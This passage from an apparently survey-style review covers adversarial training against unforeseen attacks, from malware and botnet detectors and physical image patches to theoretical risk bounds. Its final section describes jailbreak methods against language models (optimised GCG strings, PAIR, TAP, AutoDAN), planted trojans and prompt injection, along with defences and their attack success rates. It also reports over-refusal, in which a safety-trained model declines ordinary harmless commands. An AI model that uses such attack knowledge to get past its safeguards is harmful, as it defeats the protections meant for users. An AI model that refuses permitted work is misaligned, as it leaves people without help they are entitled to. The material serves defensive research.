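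For botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the realistic attack was FENCE, which changes related traffic features together to keep them consistent. For Windows malware, it was AIMED, which alters program files and tests them in a sandbox. In both cases, PGD generated the unrealistic examples, none of which satisfied the known constraints on the features. The table gives percentage accuracy under the realistic attack.

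| Task | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| News topics | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| Botnet, Neris | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet, Rbot | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet, Virut | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

On the three text collections, training on unrealistic examples gave 12% to 31% of the improvement that realistic ones gave. For botnets, unrealistic examples gave the full improvement and reduced ordinary performance less than realistic ones did. On the Virut botnet, the chance that the detector scores a random malicious example above a random harmless one was 80% without hardening, 79% after training on unrealistic PGD examples and 72% after training on realistic FENCE examples. For Windows malware, unrealistic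 examples made almost no difference.

Adding more examples of the same kind did not help. With four times as many, text classifiers were still much less protected than those trained with TextFooler, and the malware detector's accuracy did not change. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' Windows malware tests, described earlier, raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 2/255 to 8/255 did not reliably improve protection against attacks on real files.

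Training on examples that obeyed the constraints was not enough to protect the malware detector either. Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained it on examples from MoEvA2, a feature-space attack that respected every constraint they had written down, and the detector's accuracy under AIMED was 75.75%, slightly lower than with no hardening. On botnet traffic, PGD's examples broke the constraints every time, yet training on them still gave full protection.

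Their explanation concerns the direction and size of the changes. To compare directions, they calculate the cosine similarity between the realistic change δ and the unrealistic change δ′ to the same example:

δ·δ′ / (‖δ‖ ‖δ′‖)

It equals 1 if the two changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To compare sizes across tasks, they divide the length of a change by the distance from the original example to the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker wants to imitate, and call the result aggressiveness.

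Average cosine similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets and the two text collections, but only 0.39 for Windows malware. AIMED's changes averaged 42.26 in size, compared with 0.02 for PGD's. An unrealistic attack like PGD trains the detector on small changes in one direction, while the real attack, AIMED, makes large changes in another.

This account separates malware from the other tasks, but it does not explain why text classifiers gained less than botnet detectors. The directions of the two attacks' changes matched about equally well in both tasks, and the sizes matched better for text. On Neris, FENCE's changes were about four times as large as PGD's, yet training against PGD gave full protection. Other observations by Dyrmishi and colleagues may explain the difference. TextFooler's examples were more spread out than DeepWordBug's, so they covered regions that DeepWordBug's did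 not. On Neris, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port, so a detector that learns not to rely on that feature resists both.

The average for AIMED may also be misleading. The reported standard deviation is 0 for AIMED and 629 for MoEvA2, whose average is 0.02. A standard deviation of 629 is impossible for about 1,500 non-negative values with that average, so the two figures were probably swapped. If so, a few extreme files account for much of AIMED's average. The botnet result is limited because FENCE produces realistic traffic features rather than actual traffic.

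### Detectors that read raw bytes

Some malware detectors apply a neural network directly to a program's bytes rather than to hand-designed features. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues trained one such detector, MalConv, against three attacks that keep programs working. The first replaces instructions in place with equivalent ones. The second moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect. The third appends bytes to the end of the file. All three use the network's gradients to choose changes that make the program look harmless to the detector.

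They also trained on "Greedy" examples, made by overwriting the 1% of bytes that most influence the network's decision. These files no longer run. The table gives, in per cent, each attack's success rate on 100 malicious programs and the share of ordinary malware detected, with each detector set to flag 0.1% of harmless files. The rows for rewritten and moved code are averages over several training settings.

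| Trained on | Rewritten code | Moved code | Appended bytes | Ordinary malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 26 | 90 | 84 | 96 |
| Rewritten code | 10 | 81 | 83 | 95 |
| Moved code | 15 | 14 | 65 | 95 |
| Appended bytes | 16 | 66 | 30 | 90 |
| Greedy examples | 22 | 67 | 54 | 86 |
| All three attacks | 13 | 14 | 21 | 91 |

Training on moved code reduced the success of every attack, but training on rewritten code hardly helped against the other two. Lucas and colleagues suggest that moving code and appending bytes are similar because both insert blocks of bytes chosen to mislead the network. Greedy examples share this property, which may be why training on them helped even though they are not working programs. Training on them also reduced the detection of ordinary malware by ten points, more than any other method in the table.

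Training on all three attacks also gave some protection against other changes, such as renaming or adding sections of a file. Accuracy under a combination of these was 49%, compared with 23% for the original detector.

For training to work well, the changes had to be chosen to mislead the detector. Training on randomly moved code lowered the success rate of the code-moving attack from 90% to 78%, while training on code moved using gradients lowered it to 13%. The training attacks could be weaker than the real ones. Against moved code that increased file size by up to 5%, training only on 1% increases worked almost as well as training on the larger increases too. For appended bytes, when training included the larger increases, the detector caught only 17% of ordinary malware and the attack succeeded 94% of the time.

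Realisable training examples still took a long time to produce. Lucas and colleagues estimated that one pass through the training data with rewritten code would take 31 years at the speed of earlier software. They reduced this to days by improving the software, stopping attacks early and using more than 140 parallel processes. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* returns to Greedy training because of this computing time, though it acknowledges that the original form of Greedy training was far less effective.

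A defender may also be unable to obtain enough examples, however much effort they spend. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that some malicious files may have no working variant that evades a given detector, so attacking them yields nothing to train on. When a defender has only a few samples of a new malware family, the resulting examples may be few and similar. A feature-space attack is less restricted because it can generate examples without turning them into files.

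### Stickers and spectacles

Attackers can also alter a physical object before a camera photographs it. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) studies three known attacks: patterned spectacle frames that defeat face recognition, stickers that make a classifier mistake a stop sign for another sign, and patches that an attacker can place on any object. All three change only a small area of the image, but can change it drastically.

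They compared three defences. The first was ℓ∞ adversarial training, with the perturbation limit raised in stages to 16/255. The second was randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. The third, their own, trains on images partly covered by a rectangle. It slides a grey rectangle over each image to find the position that raises the loss most, then uses PGD to fill the rectangle with an adversarial pattern. The rectangle covers about 10% of a face image or 5% of a sign image.

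The table gives accuracy in per cent. The patches cover 10% or 20% of a face image, and the last column is for an ordinary ℓ∞ attack on faces.

| Training | Stop-sign stickers | 10% patch | 20% patch | ℓ∞, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.0 | 41.2 | 9.8 | 1.7 |
| ℓ∞ | 42.5 | 34.4 | 23.5 | 83.8 |
| Randomised smoothing | 62.5 | 36.3 | 24.7 | – |
| Rectangles | 90.5 | 97.8 | 81.2 | 1.1 |

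ℓ∞ training worked well against the attack it prepared for, so its poor results elsewhere come from the mismatch between attacks and not from a failure to train. Against the 10% patch it did worse than no defence at all. Training on rectangles protected well against stickers and patches but gave no protection against ℓ∞ attacks on faces. On traffic signs it gave some, with up to 47% accuracy at 8/255 compared with 25% for the ordinary network.

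The rectangle is in its own way as unrealistic as the PDF study's feature-space attacker, since spectacle frames are not rectangular and an attacker cannot always choose where to put them. But its size is limited, as it is in these physical attacks because a large alteration would look suspicious, and its position and pattern can vary. Wu and colleagues found that the protection extended to spectacle frames and to patches shaped like triangles and hearts. None of these shapes was designed to fit wholly inside a training rectangle, so this is an experimental finding with no containment guarantee.

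Protection still depended on the assumed size, and accuracy under attack fell to 24% when patches covered 25% of the face. The sticker test used only 40 stop signs. On unaltered traffic signs, the network trained on rectangles was 92.5% accurate, compared with 98.7% for the ordinary network. Wu and colleagues simulated every attack digitally, without printing or photographing anything. They consider this a harder test for the defence, because a real sticker has to keep working from different viewpoints.

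## Bounds and training methods for unforeseen attacks

No one could have used the containment guarantee to predict the protection that Wu and colleagues found against spectacle frames. To predict how a classifier will do against attacks outside the set used in training, a defender must also assume something about the classifier, the attacker or the data.

### Two parts of the gap

Dai and colleagues study targets T that allow everything in the source S and more. The defender can measure R̂(f, S), the average worst-case loss on the training examples, but cares about R(f, T), the adversarial risk under the target. The difference has two parts:

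R(f, T) − R̂(f, S) = [R(f, T) − R(f, S)] + [R(f, S) − R̂(f, S)]

The first bracket is the threat-model gap, which would remain even with unlimited data. The second is the sampling gap, which arises because the training set is finite. Earlier work had already bounded the sampling gap.

To bound the threat-model gap, Dai and colleagues split the classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a final stage that turns those numbers into class scores. The variation of h is the expected largest distance between the features of two inputs from the same perturbation set:

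V(h, N) = E[ max of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ over all x₁ and x₂ in N(x) ]

Suppose that moving the features by one unit moves the scores by at most σ, and that moving the scores by one unit moves the loss by at most ρ. Then:

R(f, T) − R(f, S) ≤ ρσ·V(h, T)

The proof compares the worst input in T(x) with the worst one in S(x). Their losses differ by at most ρσ times the distance between their features. Both inputs lie in T(x), so this distance is at most the largest feature distance between any two inputs in T(x). Averaging that largest distance over the data gives the variation.

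The earlier linear classifier with weights (2, 1) shows how loose the bound can be. If its score is the only feature, ρ and σ are both 1 for the hinge loss. The input (1, 1) has a score of 3. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move the score to any value between 1.5 and 4.5, and one with a budget of 1 can move it to any value between 0 and 6. The variation under the larger budget is 6, so the bound allows the loss to rise by 6, but the loss only rises from 0 to 1.

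Dai and colleagues also prove a tighter version, which uses the distance from each point in T(x) to the nearest point in S(x). In the example, the score of 0 is 1.5 away from the nearest score the weaker attacker can produce, so the loss can rise by at most 1.5. Unlike the simpler version, this one gives a gap of zero when S and T are the same.

### The expansion function

A defender who does not know T cannot measure the variation under T. Dai and colleagues therefore relate it to the variation under S through an expansion function s, which must satisfy

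V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every feature extractor h that training could produce. The function must also increase with its input, never fall below it, and approach zero as its input does. If such a function exists, then:

R(f, T) ≤ R(f, S) + ρσ·s(V(h, S))

The defender can then lower the bound by reducing the variation under S, even without knowing T or s, but can't tell how low the bound is without knowing s.

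If S contains only the unaltered input, the source variation is always zero while the target variation can be any size, so in general no expansion function exists. Dai and colleagues prove that one does exist for linear features when S limits the ℓp norm of a change and T also allows larger changes or changes limited in another norm. Their theorem assumes that the feature extractor has a bounded condition number, the ratio between the most and the least it can stretch a change.

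A simpler argument gives the same result without that assumption. If every change in T, shrunk by a factor of k, fits inside S, then a linear extractor's variation under T is at most k times its variation under S. If the ℓ∞ budget doubles, k is 2. The theorem's factor is at least 111 for images with 3,072 numbers, which considerably overstates the risk.

This proportionality can fail for neural networks. For a pixel that is always black, the threshold filter ReLU(a(x − 0.3)) from Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST network has zero variation under a budget of 0.3 but positive variation under any larger budget, so no expansion function exists for any class of networks that includes this filter.

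Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether expansion functions exist for neural networks, so they looked for experimental evidence. They trained 15 copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against each of two source attacks, one limited by ℓ∞ and one by ℓ2, and measured variation at many stages of training, for 315 sets of weights per source. For ℓ∞, ℓ2 and StAdv (a warping attack) as targets, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. With StAdv as the source, a straight line fitted poorly. These measurements describe the networks that this kind of training tends to produce, and do not rule out exceptions such as the threshold filter.

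### A penalty on variation

The bound suggests adding the source variation to the loss in adversarial training:

Σᵢ [ max of loss(f(x′), yᵢ) + λ · max of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

The first maximum is over x′ in S(xᵢ), and the second is over all pairs x′ and x″ in S(xᵢ). Dai and colleagues estimate the second by starting from two randomly altered copies of an image and using PGD to push their features apart. In the main experiments, the features are the network's output scores. The penalty for adding new attacks over time, described earlier, measures the distance from the unaltered image. By the triangle inequality, the largest distance between pairs is at most twice the largest distance from the unaltered image, so the two penalties are closely related.

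The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. An image counts as correct under a target attack only if it also withstands the source attack, which makes each target strictly stronger than the source. The last column covers all the attacks shown and the colour attack ReColor.

| Penalty λ | Clean | Source | ℓ∞, 12/255 | ℓ2, 1 | StAdv | All |
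|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.83 | 47.47 | 28.09 | 24.94 | 4.38 | 2.48 |
| 0.3 | 79.36 | 49.28 | 31.94 | 25.08 | 12.75 | 8.28 |
| 0.5 | 72.91 | 48.84 | 33.69 | 24.38 | 18.62 | 12.59 |

With λ = 0.5, union accuracy rises from 2.48% to 12.59%, but clean accuracy falls from 82.83% to 72.91%. Most of the gain comes from higher accuracy under StAdv attacks, and accuracy under ℓ2 attacks hardly changes. Three repeated runs gave similar results, with average union accuracy rising from 2.2% to 13.4%.

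If every input is either clean or attacked by whichever listed method works, λ = 0.5 gives higher average accuracy than no penalty only when at least about half the inputs are attacked, and λ = 0.3 only when at least about 37% are. The trade-off was better for a network trained against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, where λ = 1 raised union accuracy from 0.33% to 11.77% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

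Gradient masking does not seem to explain the gains under norm-bounded attacks, because the gradient-free part of AutoAttack found no failures that the other parts had missed. This check does not cover the largest gain, which was against StAdv, because AutoAttack does not include that attack. Dai and colleagues chose the best stage of each training run by its robust accuracy on the test images, which probably makes all the figures slightly too high.

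The bound predicted losses poorly. For a network trained against ℓ∞ changes without the penalty, the fitted line predicted a loss of 12.85 when the budget doubled to 16/255, but the measured loss was 2.44. For a network trained with the penalty, the prediction was 3.64 and the measured loss was 1.76. In one ℓ2 test, the predicted loss of 1.16 was lower than the measured loss of 1.51. A true upper bound could not be lower than the measured loss, but this one was estimated using an approximate search for the variation and a line fitted to a limited set of networks.

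A small gap also doesn't guarantee a low loss. An extractor that gives every input the same features has zero variation but is useless. In a milder case, when the target added only ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 to the ℓ∞ source, the penalised network's loss was 1.27, versus 0.93 without the penalty.

### Training on changes that people would not notice

The variation penalty keeps the source threat model, but Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, choose a broader one. They would ideally train against every change to an image that people cannot see. No formula describes that set, so they approximate it with Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), a distance between images that other researchers introduced in 2018.

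To calculate the distance, a neural network processes both images. At each position in each layer, the method rescales the network's internal values to a fixed length, so that their pattern matters more than their strength. It then adjusts for the size of the layer and joins everything into one long list φ(x). The distance is:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) minimises the worst loss over all images within a distance ε of the original, as measured by a neural network. Its attack raises the loss, with a penalty for exceeding ε. The network can be a separate one, such as the older image network AlexNet, or the classifier itself, in which case the distance measure changes during training.

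Laidlaw and colleagues checked the distance against human judgement. Online participants saw an original image and an attacked version for one second each, then said whether they were the same. Across seven types of attack at three strengths, the average AlexNet distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that participants called different. The correlation uses averages over groups of images, so the distance may be less reliable for a single image.

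The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The union covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, ℓ2 changes of up to 1, StAdv and ReColor. The last column gives accuracy under the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), which searches within an AlexNet distance of 0.5. The bottom two rows come from Dai and colleagues, who added their variation penalty to PAT.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColor | Union | LPA |
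|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| "Max" over the four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, classifier's own distance | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet distance of 1 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| PAT, AlexNet distance of 0.5, with penalty | 85.1 | 31.4 | 37.1 | 44.9 | 80.5 | 24.9 | 29.7 |
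| PAT, AlexNet distance of 1, with penalty | 72.5 | 29.4 | 35.1 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

PAT did about as well as "max" training without running any of the four attacks, and took a quarter of the time. The AlexNet version had a higher union accuracy but misclassified many more clean images. On 100 classes of ImageNet, PAT had a union accuracy of 32.5% against five attacks, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training. "Max" training required too much computation to include there.

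PAT does poorly against attacks that search within its own threat model. LPA reduced the best PAT network's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network was trained at an AlexNet distance of 1 and LPA was limited to half that distance, so the network failed on changes well within the bound used in training. To save time, PAT trains with a simplified version of LPA, which may have missed many of the worst changes.

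The variation penalty reduced this weakness considerably at a training distance of 0.5, raising accuracy under LPA from 2.2% to 29.7% and union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9%, while lowering clean accuracy by 1.5 points. At a training distance of 1, it raised union accuracy by only one point. That network scored 56.9% under a second perceptual attack and 30.8% under LPA, although both attacks search the same set. The measured accuracy therefore depends heavily on the search, and a better search might lower it further.

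### Whether attacks inside a broad set are unforeseen

Laidlaw and colleagues call the attacks in their union unforeseen because PAT never trained on them. Dai and colleagues object that the LPIPS attack is the strongest in the comparison and that its perturbation set contains a large portion of the others. If an attack is unforeseen only when the source threat model does not cover it, many of these attacks were foreseen.

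Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation of PAT's success supports this reading. The five attacks on ImageNet changed images by very different amounts in any ℓp norm but by similar amounts in LPIPS distance, so a moderate LPIPS budget could cover them all. Laidlaw and colleagues also set the attacks' budgets to be about equally noticeable to people, which favours a defence built around what people notice.

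However, coverage cannot explain the whole result. The accuracy that containment guarantees under a covered attack is at most the network's accuracy under the worst attack in the full set. For the AlexNet version of PAT without the penalty, that is at most 9.8%, well below its union accuracy of 27.8%. The accuracy beyond the guarantee is an experimental finding about these particular attacks.

A broad set is still useful to a defender who cannot list every attack in advance, but how well it covers real attacks depends on whether attackers try to stay unnoticed. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a visible patch can fall outside the set even when the object remains recognisable. Malware writers can freely add useless content, so similarity to the original is also a poor guide to what they can do.

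### Learning through access to the attacker

Some perturbation sets are too abstract to write into a training program. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) gives the example of images that the human eye cannot tell apart. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies what a learner can guarantee if it does not know the set but can interact with an attacker.

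Their strongest form of access is a perfect attack oracle. Given a classifier and a labelled example, the oracle either confirms that no permitted change causes an error or returns one that does. A simple algorithm uses it as follows:

1. Submit the current classifier and each training example to the oracle in turn.
2. Whenever the oracle returns a successful attack, update the classifier on it.
3. Stop after a full pass through the training data without a successful attack.

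The algorithm always stops if the updates come from an online learner that can make only a limited number of mistakes. The smallest such limit for a class of classifiers is its Littlestone dimension. Suppose a filter flags an email when a single number exceeds a threshold, and there are 1,024 possible thresholds. A learner that always tries the middle of the remaining range rules out half of it with each mistake, so it makes at most 10 mistakes and the algorithm finishes within 11 passes.

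With enough training examples, the resulting classifier has a low adversarial risk on fresh data for any perturbation set, if some classifier in the class has zero risk. The number of examples needed grows with the Littlestone dimension and the inverse of the target error rate. Montasser and colleagues also prove that learning with a perfect oracle is possible only when the Littlestone dimension is finite. If the threshold in the example can be any real number, this dimension is infinite. When the learner knows the perturbation set, it is enough for the VC dimension to be finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, so not knowing the perturbation set can make an easy problem unlearnable.

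*Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020) shows that an ordinary learner combined with an oracle cannot replace an online learner unless the effort grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation set.

Perfect oracles are also hard to build. Someone has to program the perturbation set into the oracle, and a perfect search is generally intractable even for simple sets. Montasser and colleagues therefore consider an imperfect attacker such as PGD, and keep the classifier that survives enough attacks in a row. A classifier that fails 1% of the time would survive 300 attacks with a probability of only about 5%, so survival is good evidence of a low error rate against that attacker. A stronger search may succeed far more often. They leave open when protection against one attacker carries over to another.

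Their third model lets the attacker change freely. The learner watches real attacks, finds out the true label after each one, and updates the classifier. Whatever the attacker does, the number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension, which is 10 in the threshold example. This is the only one of the three guarantees that covers new attacks as they appear, but it requires the defender to detect every successful attack afterwards and some classifier in the class to resist all the attacks.

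### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, drop the perturbation set and allow any test input, even one unrelated to the training data, but let the classifier abstain. The learner receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs. An attacker with full knowledge of the method may have chosen some or all of these test inputs.

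Suppose no email used to train a spam filter contains a certain word. Two filters can then agree on all the training emails but disagree about a test email with that word, and the training data do not show which is right. A classifier that abstains on such emails avoids misclassifying them. Seeing the test batch also helps it find the disagreements that affect the batch, so it does not have to reject ordinary mail as a precaution.

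For any class with a finite VC dimension, Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee a low error rate on the test inputs and a low rejection rate on inputs from the training distribution. These guarantees do not limit how many attacked inputs the classifier rejects, and Montasser and colleagues note that it may abstain on most of them. A classifier that did so would be unsuitable for a car that must respond to a stop sign with a sticker on it. Goldwasser and colleagues' main method also needs the test batch before it can classify anything in it. Classifiers trained with confidence calibration also reject unfamiliar inputs, but the support for this method is experimental.

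### Risk bounds without test data

Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, use only the training data to assess how a finished model will cope with attacks it did not train on. Their main results concern support vector regression, which predicts a band of likely values for a number. The prediction fails under attack if any permitted change moves the data point outside the band.

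The defender trains on a few altered copies of each data point and can then assess the model against a different and larger attack set A. The assessment counts the training points that meet at least one of two conditions:

- some change in A moves the point outside the band;
- one of the altered copies used in training lies exactly on the band's edge.

The first condition measures failures on the training data, and the second corrects for how closely the band fits those data. If s of N points qualify, the true risk under A lies, with a chosen level of confidence, in a calculable interval around s/N for any data distribution. The interval narrows as N grows. If the training copies include changes outside A, only the upper limit holds.

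In an artificial example with 500 points, a model trained without attacks had a count of 24, which put its risk under attack between 1.6% and 11%. Training on five versions of each point reduced the count to 7 and the upper limit on risk to 5.5%, and widened the band by 13%. These risk limits hold with 99.99% confidence.

The defender can repeat the count for attack sets of other shapes and sizes without retraining. This gives a security evaluation curve with guaranteed limits, without needing test data. Each extra set adds a small chance of error, so 30 attack strengths at 99.99% confidence each would give at least 99.7% confidence that all the limits hold.

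Campi and colleagues also tested the method on data from NASA flights of a small remotely piloted aircraft, using 1,350 data points from 12 flights. They predicted lift and treated differences between flights as attacks, so no one was actually trying to defeat the model. The risk was bounded between 4.8% and 12% for a model trained without attacks, and between 0.2% and 2.9% for a model trained on altered points. Estimates from four other flights, 7.6% and 1.4% respectively, fell within these bounds. The estimates are rough because Campi and colleagues multiplied the observed error rates by four to allow for an attacker's choice among several changes.

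These bounds cover attacks that the defender did not foresee in training but can describe at assessment. They also require convex training, which excludes ordinary neural networks. Campi and colleagues expect to extend the theory to classification, where one of its technical assumptions is harder to satisfy.

A further result does not require a limit on each individual change. Suppose the defender knows only that the real data differ from the training distribution by an average distance of at most μ. At most a share μ/R of inputs can then have moved further than R, so for any R:

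risk on the real data ≤ risk under attacks of size R + μ/R

This suits an attacker whose budget is shared across inputs, and who may alter a few drastically and leave the rest alone. The defender can try several values of R and keep the best bound. In an example with 500 points and μ = 0.001, the best bound was 20.9%, at R = 0.023. The defender still has to supply μ and cannot determine it from the training data alone.

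## Language models and the classifiers that guard them

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model comply anyway. Jailbreaks are evasion attacks on the refusal, and here too the defender trains on known attacks while users invent others. These attackers can change every word of a request as long as the answer is still useful to them, so no norm describes what they can do.

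Three kinds of attack are common. Optimised strings are sequences of tokens, often meaningless to a reader, that a search program adds to a request. Rewritten requests are requests that a person or another language model has put in other words. In multi-turn conversations, the attacker leads up to the request gradually. Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model carries out.

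### Training on optimised strings

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) adapted adversarial training to refusals with a method called R2D2. It trains the model against GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to optimise a string. One GCG search took 20 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, too long to run a new search for every training example. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves a few of them against the current model at each step. The training loss has three terms, which make the harmful answer less likely, make a fixed refusal more likely, and preserve ordinary helpfulness.

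The table gives attack success rates in per cent on 200 self-contained harmful requests. Zephyr was built from the same base model as R2D2 but had no safety training. The developers of Llama 2 Chat trained it on several rounds of attacks written by people. PAIR and TAP use another language model to rewrite the request.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
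| GCG | 90.5 | 0.0 | 34.5 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 83.4 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| PAIR | 70.0 | 57.5 | 7.5 |
| TAP | 83.0 | 76.5 | 5.5 |

R2D2 stopped GCG completely on these requests but gave little protection against PAIR and TAP. Llama 2 Chat shows the opposite pattern and is most vulnerable to optimised strings. The two models differ in many ways besides their training attacks, so the contrast is only suggestive. Zephyr is also a weak baseline because it carried out most harmful requests without any attack, so part of R2D2's improvement comes from learning to refuse at all.

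R2D2 did worse on 100 requests that refer to an accompanying text, carrying out 48% of them with no attack and 21% under GCG. The lower rate under attack suggests that the model had partly learned to recognise optimised strings and refuse requests that contained them.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues found another shortcut. The harmful training requests were mostly commands, and R2D2 answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless commands such as "Tell me a story". It answered polite versions of that request and of some harmful ones. Common tests of general ability had missed the problem because testers usually run them without the chat format that triggers the refusals.

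### Perturbing the numbers inside the model

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues attack the embeddings directly, using PGD to change each one by up to ε in ℓ2 length. Generally no text has the resulting embeddings, so this is a feature-space attack. The realisable attack is a jailbreak that someone can type. The containment guarantee does not apply, because a jailbreak can add tokens, which the embedding attack cannot do, and an ordinary change of wording can move an embedding by more than ε.

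Attacking embeddings is faster than searching for real jailbreak prompts, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also gives this as the reason for using them. An embedding attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, and training as a whole took at least 299 times less computation.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested two versions, CAT and CAPO. CAT uses a loss much like R2D2's, while CAPO trains the model to prefer the refusal to the harmful answer without moving far from its original behaviour. The table gives, in per cent, the attack success rates on 40 harmful requests and the share of the 40 harmless commands that each model answered. AutoDAN searches automatically for whole jailbreak prompts.

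| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless commands answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
| R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |

Robustness to embedding changes carried over to GCG and AutoDAN in both models, but to PAIR only with CAPO. Each request accounts for 2.5 points, so small differences mean little. On another model, Gemma, training with a one-step attack lowered GCG's success by 62.5 points, while the same fine-tuning without perturbations lowered it by only 2.5, so the perturbations were essential. One-step training therefore did not collapse here as it often does in image networks, though that test used only GCG.

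Across versions of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks correlated at 0.99 with the loss under GCG. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest using the embedding loss as a proxy for the GCG loss because it takes less compute to measure. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation rests on only four models, and the correlation does not cover attacks that rewrite the request.

The attack can also perturb the output of a hidden layer, as Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) do in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They reason that hidden layers represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so a small change there may trigger failures that a search through inputs would miss. In one test, they trained a classifier to recognise descriptions of injuries and tried it on misleading texts written by people. Hidden-layer training improved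 the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary and on misleading texts by only 1.1% more than embedding training did. On images, its advantage over ordinary adversarial training was 68%, across 18 attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark.

Casper and colleagues tested trojans, trigger phrases they had planted in a chat model through its training data, but not jailbreaks. Hidden-layer training removed the trojans better than embedding training did on one dataset but worse on another, and both methods entrenched them under some settings. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that aims the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours.

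R2D2 and CAT both train towards a fixed refusal. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model which always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, but these tests do not show whether it could correct an unsafe answer that had already begun. Perturbing a fixed set of requests also leaves most possible requests uncovered. Distributional adversarial training, which the paper describes, addresses this by generating new harmful prompts and then searching for perturbations near each one.

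*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports much better transfer between attack families than R2D2 showed. Its defence selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. When trained as usual on plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people and GCG strings, the defence rejects 96.6% of attacks on average. It rejected 96.4% when trained only on plain requests, without any jailbreaks, 98.3% when trained only on human-written jailbreaks, and 97.2% when trained only on GCG strings. Over-refusal rates were 10% to 11% in every case. A high average can still include one attack that often succeeds, and attackers can adapt to a defence. *The attacker moves second*, a 2025 study cited in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material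 that a model reads).

### Larger models and moved attacks

Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between size and robustness within families of chat models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined whether size affects transfer. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues turned language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, where a successful attack is easier to define than in open conversation. Without adversarial training, larger models were often, but not reliably, more robust.

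They then trained the classifiers in rounds, each time adding 200 examples with GCG strings calculated against the current model. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. The tests of transfer changed one part of the attack at a time:

- **A weaker search.** Protection against GCG carried over well to BEAST, which also adds a string but does not use gradients. Size made no difference.
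- **A stronger search.** Training on random strings lowered GCG's success against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and helped large models less.
- **A new position.** All the training strings came at the end of the text. When the attacker inserted the string 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the start, no model was reliably protected.

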